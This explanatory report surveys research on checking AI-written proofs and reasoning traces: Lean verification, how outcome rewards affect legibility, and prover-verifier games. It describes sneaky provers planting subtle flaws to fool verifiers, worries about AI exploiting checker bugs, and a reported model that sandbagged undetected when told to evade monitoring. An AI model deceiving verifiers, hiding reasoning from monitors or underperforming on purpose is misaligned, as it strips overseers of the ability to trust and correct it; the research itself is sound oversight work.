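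Sometimes the code proves something other than the paper's main theorem. Of 290 OpenAI mathematics papers released with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem at all. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it proves the conjecture.

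### Checking the steps

Lean uses a small program called the kernel to check every inference. The kernel would still accept a proof that declared a convenient assumption as an axiom, so Rubinstein listed the axioms that the main theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard ones. He also ran nanoda, which checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems use and found no errors.

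The checking programs can also contain bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked. Still, he wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof, based on set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem. It accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's kernel and several checkers written in other programming languages.

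The communities also ran these checkers on an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere. An undetected error would have to get past several independently written programs, including one that has been formally proved correct, which gives more assurance than human reviewers can give for a long argument.

### Understanding the argument

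As with the four-colour theorem, accepting the proof doesn't require understanding it. The checkers don't identify which ideas matter or why the approach succeeds.

The shorter proof helps only a little. At five seconds a line, someone could read its 76,000 lines in about two weeks of full-time work, but wouldn't have time to understand them. Sernau and colleagues also produced an edition intended to be more readable, but it has about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many.

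Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide in the ordinary language of number theory. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and unfinished. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one central inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen claims that it doesn't prove outright. Its readers therefore still depend on Lean for the central part of the argument. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it will take years to extract the ideas.

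## Does rewarding only right answers make reasoning harder to check?

Rewarding only right answers can make reasoning harder to check, but it doesn't always. In experiments with small models, traces often lost their content on tasks the models could solve without writing steps, and gained detail on tasks where the steps helped. OpenAI and Anthropic report that the traces of some of their 2026 models are harder to monitor or interpret than those of earlier models, but no one has shown that rewarding only right answers is the cause.

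### How the reward reaches the steps

In a common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes a group of attempts at each problem. The training program then gives each attempt a score, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a model tries the pens problem eight times and gets the right answer, $36, four times. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Training raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. The four-pack trace, the sales-tax trace and the bare $36 all get the same advantage. If all eight attempts are right, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing more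 from that problem, however bad the traces are.

Many individual steps therefore get the wrong signal. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports on 1,000 solutions from the small model Qwen3-8B. An outcome reward would reinforce the 18.2% of steps that were wrong in solutions with a right answer, and discourage the 49.9% of steps that were correct in solutions with a wrong answer.

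The traces still change during training, because some kinds of text lead to right answers more often than others. If a model rounds correctly more often after writing out the division, training will favour traces that include the division. If the model gets $36 just as often without the division, training does nothing to keep it in the trace. Shorthand that only the model can use would also survive if it led to right answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on using traces to oversee AI systems, warns about such shorthand. Earlier training relied almost entirely on text that people had written or rated, but as outcome-based training grows, traces may drift away from readable language.

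### Emptier traces on tasks that don't need them

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, separately on each of 40 kinds of puzzle and exercise that a program can mark, such as small sudokus, ciphers and matrix rotations. They chose tasks that the model could already do some of the time. Before and after training, they measured Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), which tests whether a verifier given the trace reaches the same answer with and without the question.

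They also measured how much the model's own answer depended on the trace. To do this, they cut the trace after *k* tokens and made the model answer immediately. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that it then gives to its original answer, and *p*_T the probability after the whole trace of *T* tokens. Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR, is the average difference between the two:

CIR = (1 / *T*) × Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T), summed over *k* = 1, …, *T*.

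JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model gives the answer $36 a probability of 99% before it writes anything, and it stays there, CIR is close to 0. A trace with low CIR can still be easy to check, but when the answer doesn't depend on the trace, the reward does nothing to keep the steps clear.

SR fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and CIR fell on 19. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model had practically settled on its answer before writing its reasoning. Tasks with clear traces before training tended to have clear traces afterward, with a rank correlation of 0.62 between SR before and after training.

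Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the other tasks. The 50-point threshold is only a rough guide, though. In a separate run on the hardest problems in the MATH collection, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while SR rose from 0.23 to 0.42 and CIR from 0.23 to 0.51.

On a task of rearranging a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its traces shrank to general plans with no intermediate grids. The most extreme case came from another model, Llama-3.2-3B, on a number puzzle called futoshiki. By the end of training, its trace was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

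Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could learn many of these tasks without written reasoning, so they trained it again on the same tasks but made it answer immediately. On tasks where both SR and CIR had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly. On tasks where either measure had ended high, it was about 18 points more accurate. The traces therefore lost their content mostly on tasks where they weren't improving accuracy.

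Model size also made a difference. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended training with low scores on both measures for most tasks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's SR generally rose during training, but its CIR still ended near zero on some tasks.

### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues first tried showing the model good examples before reinforcement learning. They took eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero and had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write solutions as if teaching a student. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, but not the final answers, and then applied the usual outcome reward. The table shows approximate final scores.

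| Example traces | SR | CIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.45–0.5 | 0.18–0.28 |
| 64 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| 512 | 0.75 | 0.4 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. On the grid task, the model now wrote out the grid after each operation, so anyone can check those lines. For example, it reversed the rows 8 5 5 and 7 6 4 to get 5 5 8 and 4 6 7, and then cropped the first column.

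The other remedy needs no examples. It adds a term to the reward:

reward = outcome reward + α × SR,

where α sets how much the extra term counts. A second version uses CIR instead. With a weight of 1, each version raised the measure it rewarded without lowering final accuracy, and usually raised the other measure too. The added reward did not reliably help the model learn tasks on which it had almost no success to begin with.

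Once a measure becomes part of the reward, a model may learn to raise the score without making its reasoning easier to check. Yu and colleagues used a stricter form of SR to guard against one such trick, copying the question into the trace, and that score also rose. But they used GPT-4o-mini both to give the reward and to evaluate the result, and they did not test whether readers found more errors in the new traces. They also ran the SR version only once per setting because of the cost of calling the verifier on every attempt.

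### Nonsense before a coherent answer

Traces can also become hard to read. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, from 2025, examined 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and characters from other languages into their traces, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' traces were much more legible. Among models trained the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible traces, and legibility got worse on harder questions.

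The illegible text may have helped the models. When the researchers cut traces off at a legibility threshold and made the models answer from what was left, accuracy fell by 53%. However, shortening a readable trace would also lower accuracy, so the drop doesn't prove that the illegible text carried information. The researchers consider several explanations for the text, including hidden messages, leftovers from training that no longer serve a purpose, and other side effects of training.

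This result is hard to reconcile with Emmons and colleagues' study, in which R1 averaged 99.2% for legibility. If an illegible trace scores at most 2 out of 4, at most 1.6% of R1's traces in that study could have been illegible. Emmons and colleagues rated only traces that led to right answers, which may have excluded many of the least legible ones. Differences in the questions and in the standard for legibility may explain the rest of the gap.

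Claude models were also trained by reinforcement learning, so it does not inevitably produce strange text. The starting point may matter, since in Yu and colleagues' experiments the clarity of traces before training predicted their clarity afterwards.

### Text that suits models and text that suits people

The text that is most useful to a model is not always the easiest for people to follow, so outcome rewards may not produce readable traces. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) found an example of this mismatch in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*. They trained four small Llama and Qwen models to imitate different kinds of reasoning about questions such as which events happened at the same time. The training text was either R1's raw traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or short correct traces that a program had built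 from the relevant facts.

Three of the four models became most accurate when trained on R1's raw traces. The program's traces, though correct at every step, did worse than the summaries and explanations.

People had nearly the opposite preference. Bhambri and colleagues showed each kind of trace to 25 online participants, who rated five examples on a scale from 1 to 5. When asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, participants rated R1's traces 3.46, the later explanations 4.28, the summaries 4.54 and the program's traces 4.84. They also found R1's traces the most mentally demanding and frustrating to read.

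The experiment used imitation rather than outcome rewards, so it shows only that useful training text need not be readable. Participants also rated how well they followed the reasoning but did not look for mistakes, and in Lim and colleagues' experiment such ratings did not reliably show how well people detected errors. R1's traces still scored above the middle of the scale, so people found them tiring but comprehensible.

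### The case that outcome rewards improve reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that outcome rewards make valid reasoning more common. They start with a puzzle about Pass@K, the probability that at least one of *K* attempts has the right answer. On some mathematics tests, a model trained with outcome rewards does better than the original model at *K* = 1, but the original catches up when both get hundreds of attempts. Some researchers concluded from this that training only makes the model more likely to use reasoning it was already capable of.

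Wen and colleagues suspected that the original model was getting many of its right answers by luck. Their own measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a model judge finds the reasoning correct. If *G* attempts include *D* that meet both conditions, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(*G* − *D*, *K*) / C(*G*, *K*),

where C(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* items from *n*. For example, suppose 10 of 100 attempts have the right answer but only two of those have valid reasoning. The chance that ten randomly chosen attempts include a right answer is 67%, while the chance that they include a right answer with valid reasoning is only 19%.

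On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the original Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version on Pass@K, but the trained version stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was smaller on two easier test sets, and training did not improve results on a set with many physics problems.

Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the improvement. Let *p* be the share of attempts with valid reasoning, α the probability that valid reasoning leads to a right answer, and β the same probability for invalid reasoning. The average reward is *p*α + (1 − *p*)β. Attempts with valid reasoning therefore beat the average by

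α − [*p*α + (1 − *p*)β] = (1 − *p*)(α − β),

and attempts with invalid reasoning fall short of it by *p*(α − β). With *p* = 20%, α = 90% and β = 30%, the average is 0.42, so valid attempts are on average 0.48 above it and invalid ones 0.12 below. Training then makes valid reasoning more common, although no one has checked a single step.

The argument depends on α being greater than β. It would fail if the training set contained only pen orders for which the sales-tax method happens to give the right price. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption may fail when a model has learned false beliefs that happen to lead to right answers. They suspect that this contributed to the poor readability of DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

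Their theorem also concerns whether the steps are valid, rather than whether a reader can check them. A model that compressed its valid steps until few readers could check them would still get the full reward.

### Right answers with flawed steps

Training can stop before the flaws are gone. Wen and colleagues repeated the training and looked at questions that the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time. After 400 training steps, the median share of right answers with valid reasoning was about 70%. Nearly all attempts at these questions earned the same reward, so the outcome reward could do little to remove the remaining errors in reasoning.

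Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found a similar level of flawed reasoning but no improvement during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Qwen family and used a larger model to look for unreliable reasoning. The smaller model's accuracy rose steadily, while the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. At a constant 30%, right answers with flawed reasoning become more common as accuracy rises. They would make up 6% of all attempts at 20% accuracy and 18% at 60% accuracy.

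Some of these flaws may be harmless, since model judges identified them. Ding and colleagues found that many judges objected to trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction. But human annotators have confirmed the problem. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four people study right answers with unsound reasoning from a small Qwen model trained with outcome rewards. They counted 131 flaws of six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out *x* = 0.

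Another 21 were what Mang and colleagues call miracle steps, in which the model states the right result without deriving it. One problem was to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. The model tried two pairs, which failed, then wrote down the correct pair without explaining how it found it. It checked the case *n* = 1 and stated that the problem was solved. A careful reader can spot an unjustified division, but a miracle step gives the reader little more to check than the answer alone would.

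Memory may explain some of these jumps. When the researchers had the model give its 64 most likely answers without any reasoning, the right one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types.

Stronger models made the same kinds of mistake less often. Mang and colleagues gave them 32 problems on which every right answer from the small model had come from unsound reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, four of them with flawed reasoning, while OpenAI's smaller o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with flawed reasoning. Because the researchers chose problems that tend to produce this kind of error, flawed reasoning is probably less common on ordinary problems.

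### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny model on school arithmetic and had GPT-4o label errors in its traces. They report that training made the traces more coherent, but stress that coherent traces aren't necessarily valid. The largest gain, from 0% to about 85%, was on problems that only the trained model solved. This gain is partly an effect of the definition, because any trace with a wrong answer counted as incoherent, so the untrained model could only score 0% on these problems. Coherence also rose on problems that both versions solved, but GPT-4o's labels matched human ones only 57.8% of the time.

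In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied monitorability, or how well a trace lets a monitor recognise what influenced the model. They added hints to questions and had a second model, the monitor, judge from the trace whether a hint had affected the answer. The score is the share of affected cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of unaffected cases it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% of affected cases and raises false alarms on 10% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

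Monitorability rose early in training and then mostly levelled off. The average for two small models rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps, depending on the training data, and changed by between −0.04 and +0.09 over the next 500. Xiong and colleagues measured the later change from the highest early score, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Training on a mixture of subjects, or on tasks that require following precise instructions, improved monitorability most. Monitorability did not reliably improve when performance did.

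The table compares the studies that followed traces through training.

| Study | Quantity measured | Reader | Effect of outcome rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Whether the trace is self-contained | GPT-4o-mini | Fell on 17 of 40 tasks |
| Wen and colleagues | Whether right answers have valid reasoning | 8-billion-parameter judge | Improved, but flaws remained |
| Ding and colleagues | Share of right answers with flawed reasoning | 32-billion-parameter judge | Stayed near 30% |
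| Samineni and colleagues | Errors in arithmetic traces | GPT-4o | Fewer errors |
| Xiong and colleagues | Whether the trace reveals the use of a hint | 32-billion-parameter monitor | Rose early, then mostly levelled off |

These findings are compatible. Wen and colleagues studied competition mathematics, where a model usually needs to work through the steps, and Yu and colleagues also saw improvement on hard mathematics. SR fell on tasks that a small model could often learn to do without writing anything useful. None of the five studies measured how a given reader's ability to find faulty steps changed during training, which would be the most direct test of verifiability.

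### Frontier models

Evidence from the leading companies suggests that reasoning is becoming harder to read, though it comes from comparing finished models. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 system card, describes the reasoning text of the Mythos 5 model as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*, a blog post, quotes another Claude model's system card as reporting some increase in illegible thinking, mostly highly compressed reasoning rather than gibberish.

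*The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that published excerpts from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use words such as "marinade" and "illusions" in strange ways. It adds that the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports more language mixing than in earlier models.

The clearest decline in monitorability is in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its traces contain and is less likely to include incriminating information in them. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability at most output lengths. OpenAI found no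 sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text.

Outcome rewards may not have caused Astra's decline. The news site Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that lets the model repeat internal computation without writing it down, and links this to less legible traces. Monitorability also differs from verifiability. A trace that conceals a plan to underperform could still contain algebra that anyone can check.

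The small-model results therefore apply only partly to larger models. The mechanism is the same at any size, because an outcome reward never depends on the trace. But greater ability could make traces easier or harder to check. A stronger model can solve more problems without writing the steps, so more tasks would be of the kind where Yu and colleagues saw traces lose their content. Yet their largest model wrote more self-contained traces than their smallest. The reported problems also differ, since the small models often wrote vague plans, while the companies mostly describe dense or evasive text. To isolate the effect of the reward, someone would have to train the same large model with different rewards and compare the raw traces, and for most leading models only the developer could do that.

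## Can models be trained to write reasoning that is easier to check?

Training can keep a model's reasoning easy to check while the model gets better at solving problems, at least in school mathematics. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI rewarded a model for convincing a much weaker one. People then judged its solutions more accurately than those of a model trained only for right answers, but it solved fewer problems. Later studies have tried to avoid this loss in performance or tackled harder problems, but none of those described here tested whether people found more errors.

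### The game, round by round

In the prover-verifier game, a strong prover learns to write solutions while a weaker verifier learns to judge them. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced the game and reported that verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive. Such verifiers never see a misleading argument during training. Kirchner and colleagues therefore gave one large model two roles. In the helpful role, it was instructed to solve the problem and explain every step. In the sneaky role, it was also instructed to add a subtle flaw that changed the answer, without pointing it out.

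The prover and the verifier both belonged to the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, and from 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT generated. The researchers split them in half so that the two models never trained on the same problem.

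Each round begins by training the verifier to score right solutions higher than wrong ones to the same problem. In the first round, the untrained prover writes these solutions. In later rounds, some come from the provers of earlier rounds, so the training data includes the tricks that led earlier verifiers to give wrong solutions high scores.

Next, the prover receives one of the two roles at random and writes a batch of solutions, which the new verifier scores. Reinforcement learning then updates the prover. Both models start the next round from their original state, and only the mixture of solutions used to train the verifier changes.

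The reward depends on *V′*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in the batch:

reward = role × answer × *V′* if *V′* > 0, and −1 otherwise.

Here "role" is +1 for helpful and −1 for sneaky, and "answer" is +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The table applies the formula to four solutions to the pens problem, using invented scores.

| Solution | Verifier's score | *V′* | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
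|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four packs (right) | 2 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Three packs (wrong) | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Sales tax (right) | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Bare $36 (right) | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The four-pack trace gets the most reward in the helpful role, and the three-pack trace gets the most in the sneaky role. But in the helpful role, the answer $36 without any steps gets less reward than the three-pack trace, even though $36 is right. This violates the equilibrium theorem's assumption that a solution that fits the role always gets more reward than one that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues departed from the theory because training worked better when persuasiveness took priority.

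They also tried a reward closer to the theory, with a fixed penalty for every solution that didn't fit the role. With this stricter reward, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The researchers suspected that the two roles had developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the mistakes. To test this, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. With the stricter reward, it could tell the roles apart throughout training. With the reward in the table, it was almost always right at the end of the first round but close to chance in the last.

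With the reward in the table, the sneaky prover needed more training in each round to find wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. To attack the verifiers, the researchers also trained separate provers only in the sneaky role, using three different rewards. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size stayed vulnerable to two of the three attacks through most of the five rounds.

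### People with 45 seconds per solution

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover with only an outcome reward. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. After about 8,000 steps, accuracy fell sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

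The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from different stages of both kinds of training. Contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use scratch paper or a calculator. Nobody told them whether their judgements were correct, and they worked for at most four hours in total to limit learning and fatigue. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

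Contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and less accurate with solutions from the model trained only for correctness, especially on problems that the model often got wrong. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a post about the study, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions.

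With the helpful prover, contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as they judged the starting model's, though the starting model solved far fewer problems. The starting model had learned from derivations written by people, so its solutions were already clear. The game preserved that clarity during training but did not improve it.

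The time limit may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of training. Contractors had to guess when they ran out of time, which would happen more often with a model that solves every problem several ways. With ten minutes per solution, the gap might be smaller, though extra time would help less with unintelligible text.

The choice of solutions also limits the result. Kirchner and colleagues showed contractors equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so they dropped problems that a model always solved or always failed, about a third in each round. The wrong solutions were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how well people detect errors that a model makes on purpose.

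### Subtler flaws

The sneaky prover's errors became harder to see. In one problem, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36, which a reader can reject without looking at the question. In round 3, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. This arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to compare the first step with the question to find the mistake.

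Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short portions of the wrong solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low, so the flaws became concentrated in fewer portions. But one late solution, from round 3, still had obvious errors, including the claims that November has 11 days and that 70 ÷ 75 is 16.67.

The human evidence on these solutions is weak. Contractors became less accurate at judging them from round to round, but this was in a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. Only ten people took part. They had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could have caused the decline, though practice would have hidden part of any real decline.

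### How weak the verifier should be

The game worked only with verifiers within a certain size range. The table gives each verifier's size relative to the prover's, measured by the computing power used in initial training.

| Verifier's relative size | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Training much like that in the main experiment |
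| Equal | Accurate provers, but poor legibility and no gain in robustness |

When trained with the smallest verifier, the prover begins its solution to the problem about Shawna's father with a long passage about defining "useful concepts" and gives the answer as 385 dollars. A verifier that can't follow arithmetic still scores some texts higher than others, and the prover learns to write whatever scores well. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that checking may be impossible for a model this limited.

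If the verifier is instead as large as the prover, the sneaky prover can predict the verifier's mistakes more easily because the two models are so similar. The researchers caution that badly chosen training settings might also explain the failures at both ends of the range of verifier sizes, since they had tuned the mixture of earlier solutions for a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size. Their human data on the equal-sized verifier come from the flawed pilot.

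### From small models to people

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small model also helped people. Their main experiment is good evidence of this for school arithmetic, because contractors' accuracy rose during training and the reward used no human ratings. In these problems, a small model and a hurried person may both benefit from things such as short calculations and a clear source for every number.

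But making a verifier harder to fool doesn't necessarily help people judge solutions. In another version of the game, the prover had no roles and its reward was just the verifier's score. The verifiers generally became more robust, but contractors were no better at judging solutions after three rounds. This finding also comes from the pilot, so it is only a reason for caution.

Small models may be a worse stand-in for human readers in other subjects. An expert in tax law knows things that a small model doesn't, and a small model can read a thousand steps without tiring. A prover trained against the small model might explain facts the expert already knows, or write far more than the expert would read. Kirchner and colleagues used only one dataset, with short and fairly standard solutions, and they too call for more extensive human studies.

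The method also needs problems with known answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. Kirchner and colleagues hope that clear writing learned on such problems will carry over to other problems, but they did not test this.

### The legibility tax

The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when developers train it to be checkable as well as correct. According to OpenAI, the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee put the final accuracies at about 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone, a tax of 20 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

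One possible cause is that the same text has to serve two purposes. A model may need to explore, repeat itself and abandon false starts to find an answer, but a reader checking the answer wants a short argument. If training discourages the messy text, the model may solve fewer problems. Kim and Lee suggest that the loss may come partly from the prover having no private reasoning before it writes its solution.

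Training the model to produce wrong answers in the sneaky role may also harm its work in the helpful role, because one model plays both. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues name the shared weights as a possible reason. Another possible reason is the reward, since a right but unconvincing solution received less than a wrong but convincing one.

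The measured loss in accuracy depends partly on the choice of baseline. The researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. A fair comparison would plot accuracy against human error rates throughout both kinds of training to show how much accuracy each method loses for the same clarity.

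### A separate translator

If the tax comes from using one text for two purposes, developers could use two texts. Kirchner and colleagues proposed this as future work, and Kim and Lee did it in their decoupled game. They first train a solver to get right answers, then stop training it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions for the verifier. The translator's reward includes a penalty for changing the answer.

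The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it must argue for a wrong answer. It receives the correct answer so that it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid. As in the original game, the verifier trains on solutions from both roles and from earlier rounds.

Kim and Lee used Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, as both solver and translator. The verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained on 16,000 school arithmetic problems and tested on another 1,024.

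| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. This follows from the design, because a translator that copied every solution word for word would have kept all of the accuracy without making the solutions easier to check. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They did find that the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and they judged from samples that the translations had become shorter and better structured.

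The 34.7-point accuracy loss in Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game is much larger than the loss in OpenAI's. The two experiments used different models and training algorithms, and Kim and Lee stopped the ordinary game at round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. Their result confirms that the game can reduce accuracy, but it is a poor guide to how much a strong model would lose.

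Their published samples also raise doubts about how checkable the translations are. In one problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the solver must find the total. It calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the translator writes down the 42 and the 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator shows the same two steps and answers 126.

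The first of these texts, which Kim and Lee describe as getting straight to the point, leaves out the addition, the only step that separates the right answer from the wrong one. A reader can easily supply it here, but on a harder problem a similar omission would leave the reader to work out the decisive step alone. One sample can't show how common such omissions are. A count of them would have been more informative than the accuracy figures.

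The reward may also guide the translator poorly when the solver is wrong. In the theoretical version of the game, the translator gets a higher reward for making the wrong answer more convincing. Kim and Lee changed this for training, so that a translation of a wrong answer lost points if it scored above average and lost even more if it scored below average. A reader would want the translator to set out a bad argument plainly enough that the mistake is visible, but neither version clearly rewards this.

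### What a translation can hide

A translation, like any proof written afterwards, can let a reader check one answer while hiding the method that produced it. If the solver priced 40 pens by the sales-tax method and the translator wrote the four-pack trace, the reader could confirm the $36 price but would not learn that the solver's method fails on other orders.

Kim and Lee instruct the translator to use "the exact same reasoning and answer" as the solver, but the reward depends only on the answer and the verifier's score for the text. If replacing a bad argument with a good one raises that score, training will encourage the translator to replace it.

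Another argument for keeping the two texts apart is that direct pressure on a model's reasoning might, as Kirchner and colleagues warn, teach the model to hide its intentions as well as reduce its accuracy. The solver in the decoupled game is never rewarded for looking convincing, so its raw trace is not under that pressure. Developers could keep the raw trace to study how the model works and give users the translation to check the answer. This would help only if the raw trace is still readable, which the solver's outcome reward does not ensure.

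### Harder problems

Several groups have applied related methods to harder tasks, but each changed an important part of the original experiment. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) used computer code instead of arithmetic. The task was to decide whether a program met its description, and half the programs contained a small bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o played the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini played the verifier, which could question the prover. After eight rounds of training, the best versions of this setup improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. The prover argued about programs it had not written, so the study doesn't show that models can learn to write code that is easier to check.

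On hard science questions, a small verifier can resist some deception even without this kind of training. Zhang and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a plausible wrong answer to graduate-level questions against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 conversations. This rose to 18 when the researchers told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, though the difference could be chance. These rates may understate what a trained attacker could do, because Sonnet had not trained against Haiku, and in OpenAI's game sneaky provers found convincing wrong solutions only after many steps of practice.

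Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a verifier to train a model on olympiad proofs, which have no final number to compare with a known answer. Experts graded sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier learned to list the faults in a proof and predict its grade. At first, the verifier could earn full reward by correctly predicting a low grade but inventing the faults, so the researchers trained another model to check whether the faults were real. This raised the average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by that model, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the predicted grades less accurate.

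The verifier's grade then made up most of the reward for the model that wrote the proofs. The rest depended on how honestly and accurately the model assessed its own proof, so admitting a fault could raise its reward. As the proofs improved, the researchers had the verifier examine new ones many times and used the confirmed faults as new training data. Using a lot of computing power, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. Human experts graded these proofs.

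This is strong evidence that rewarding sound steps can work on difficult mathematics, but weaker evidence about checkability, because the proof writer and the verifier were versions of the same model and neither had a sneaky role. In OpenAI's experiments, a verifier as large as the prover led to poor legibility. A verifier this strong may also accept gaps that a weaker reader can't fill. Roytburg and colleagues point out this danger even for text that seems coherent from line to line. Shao and colleagues measured whether the proofs were right, but not how long the experts took to grade them or how many errors they missed.

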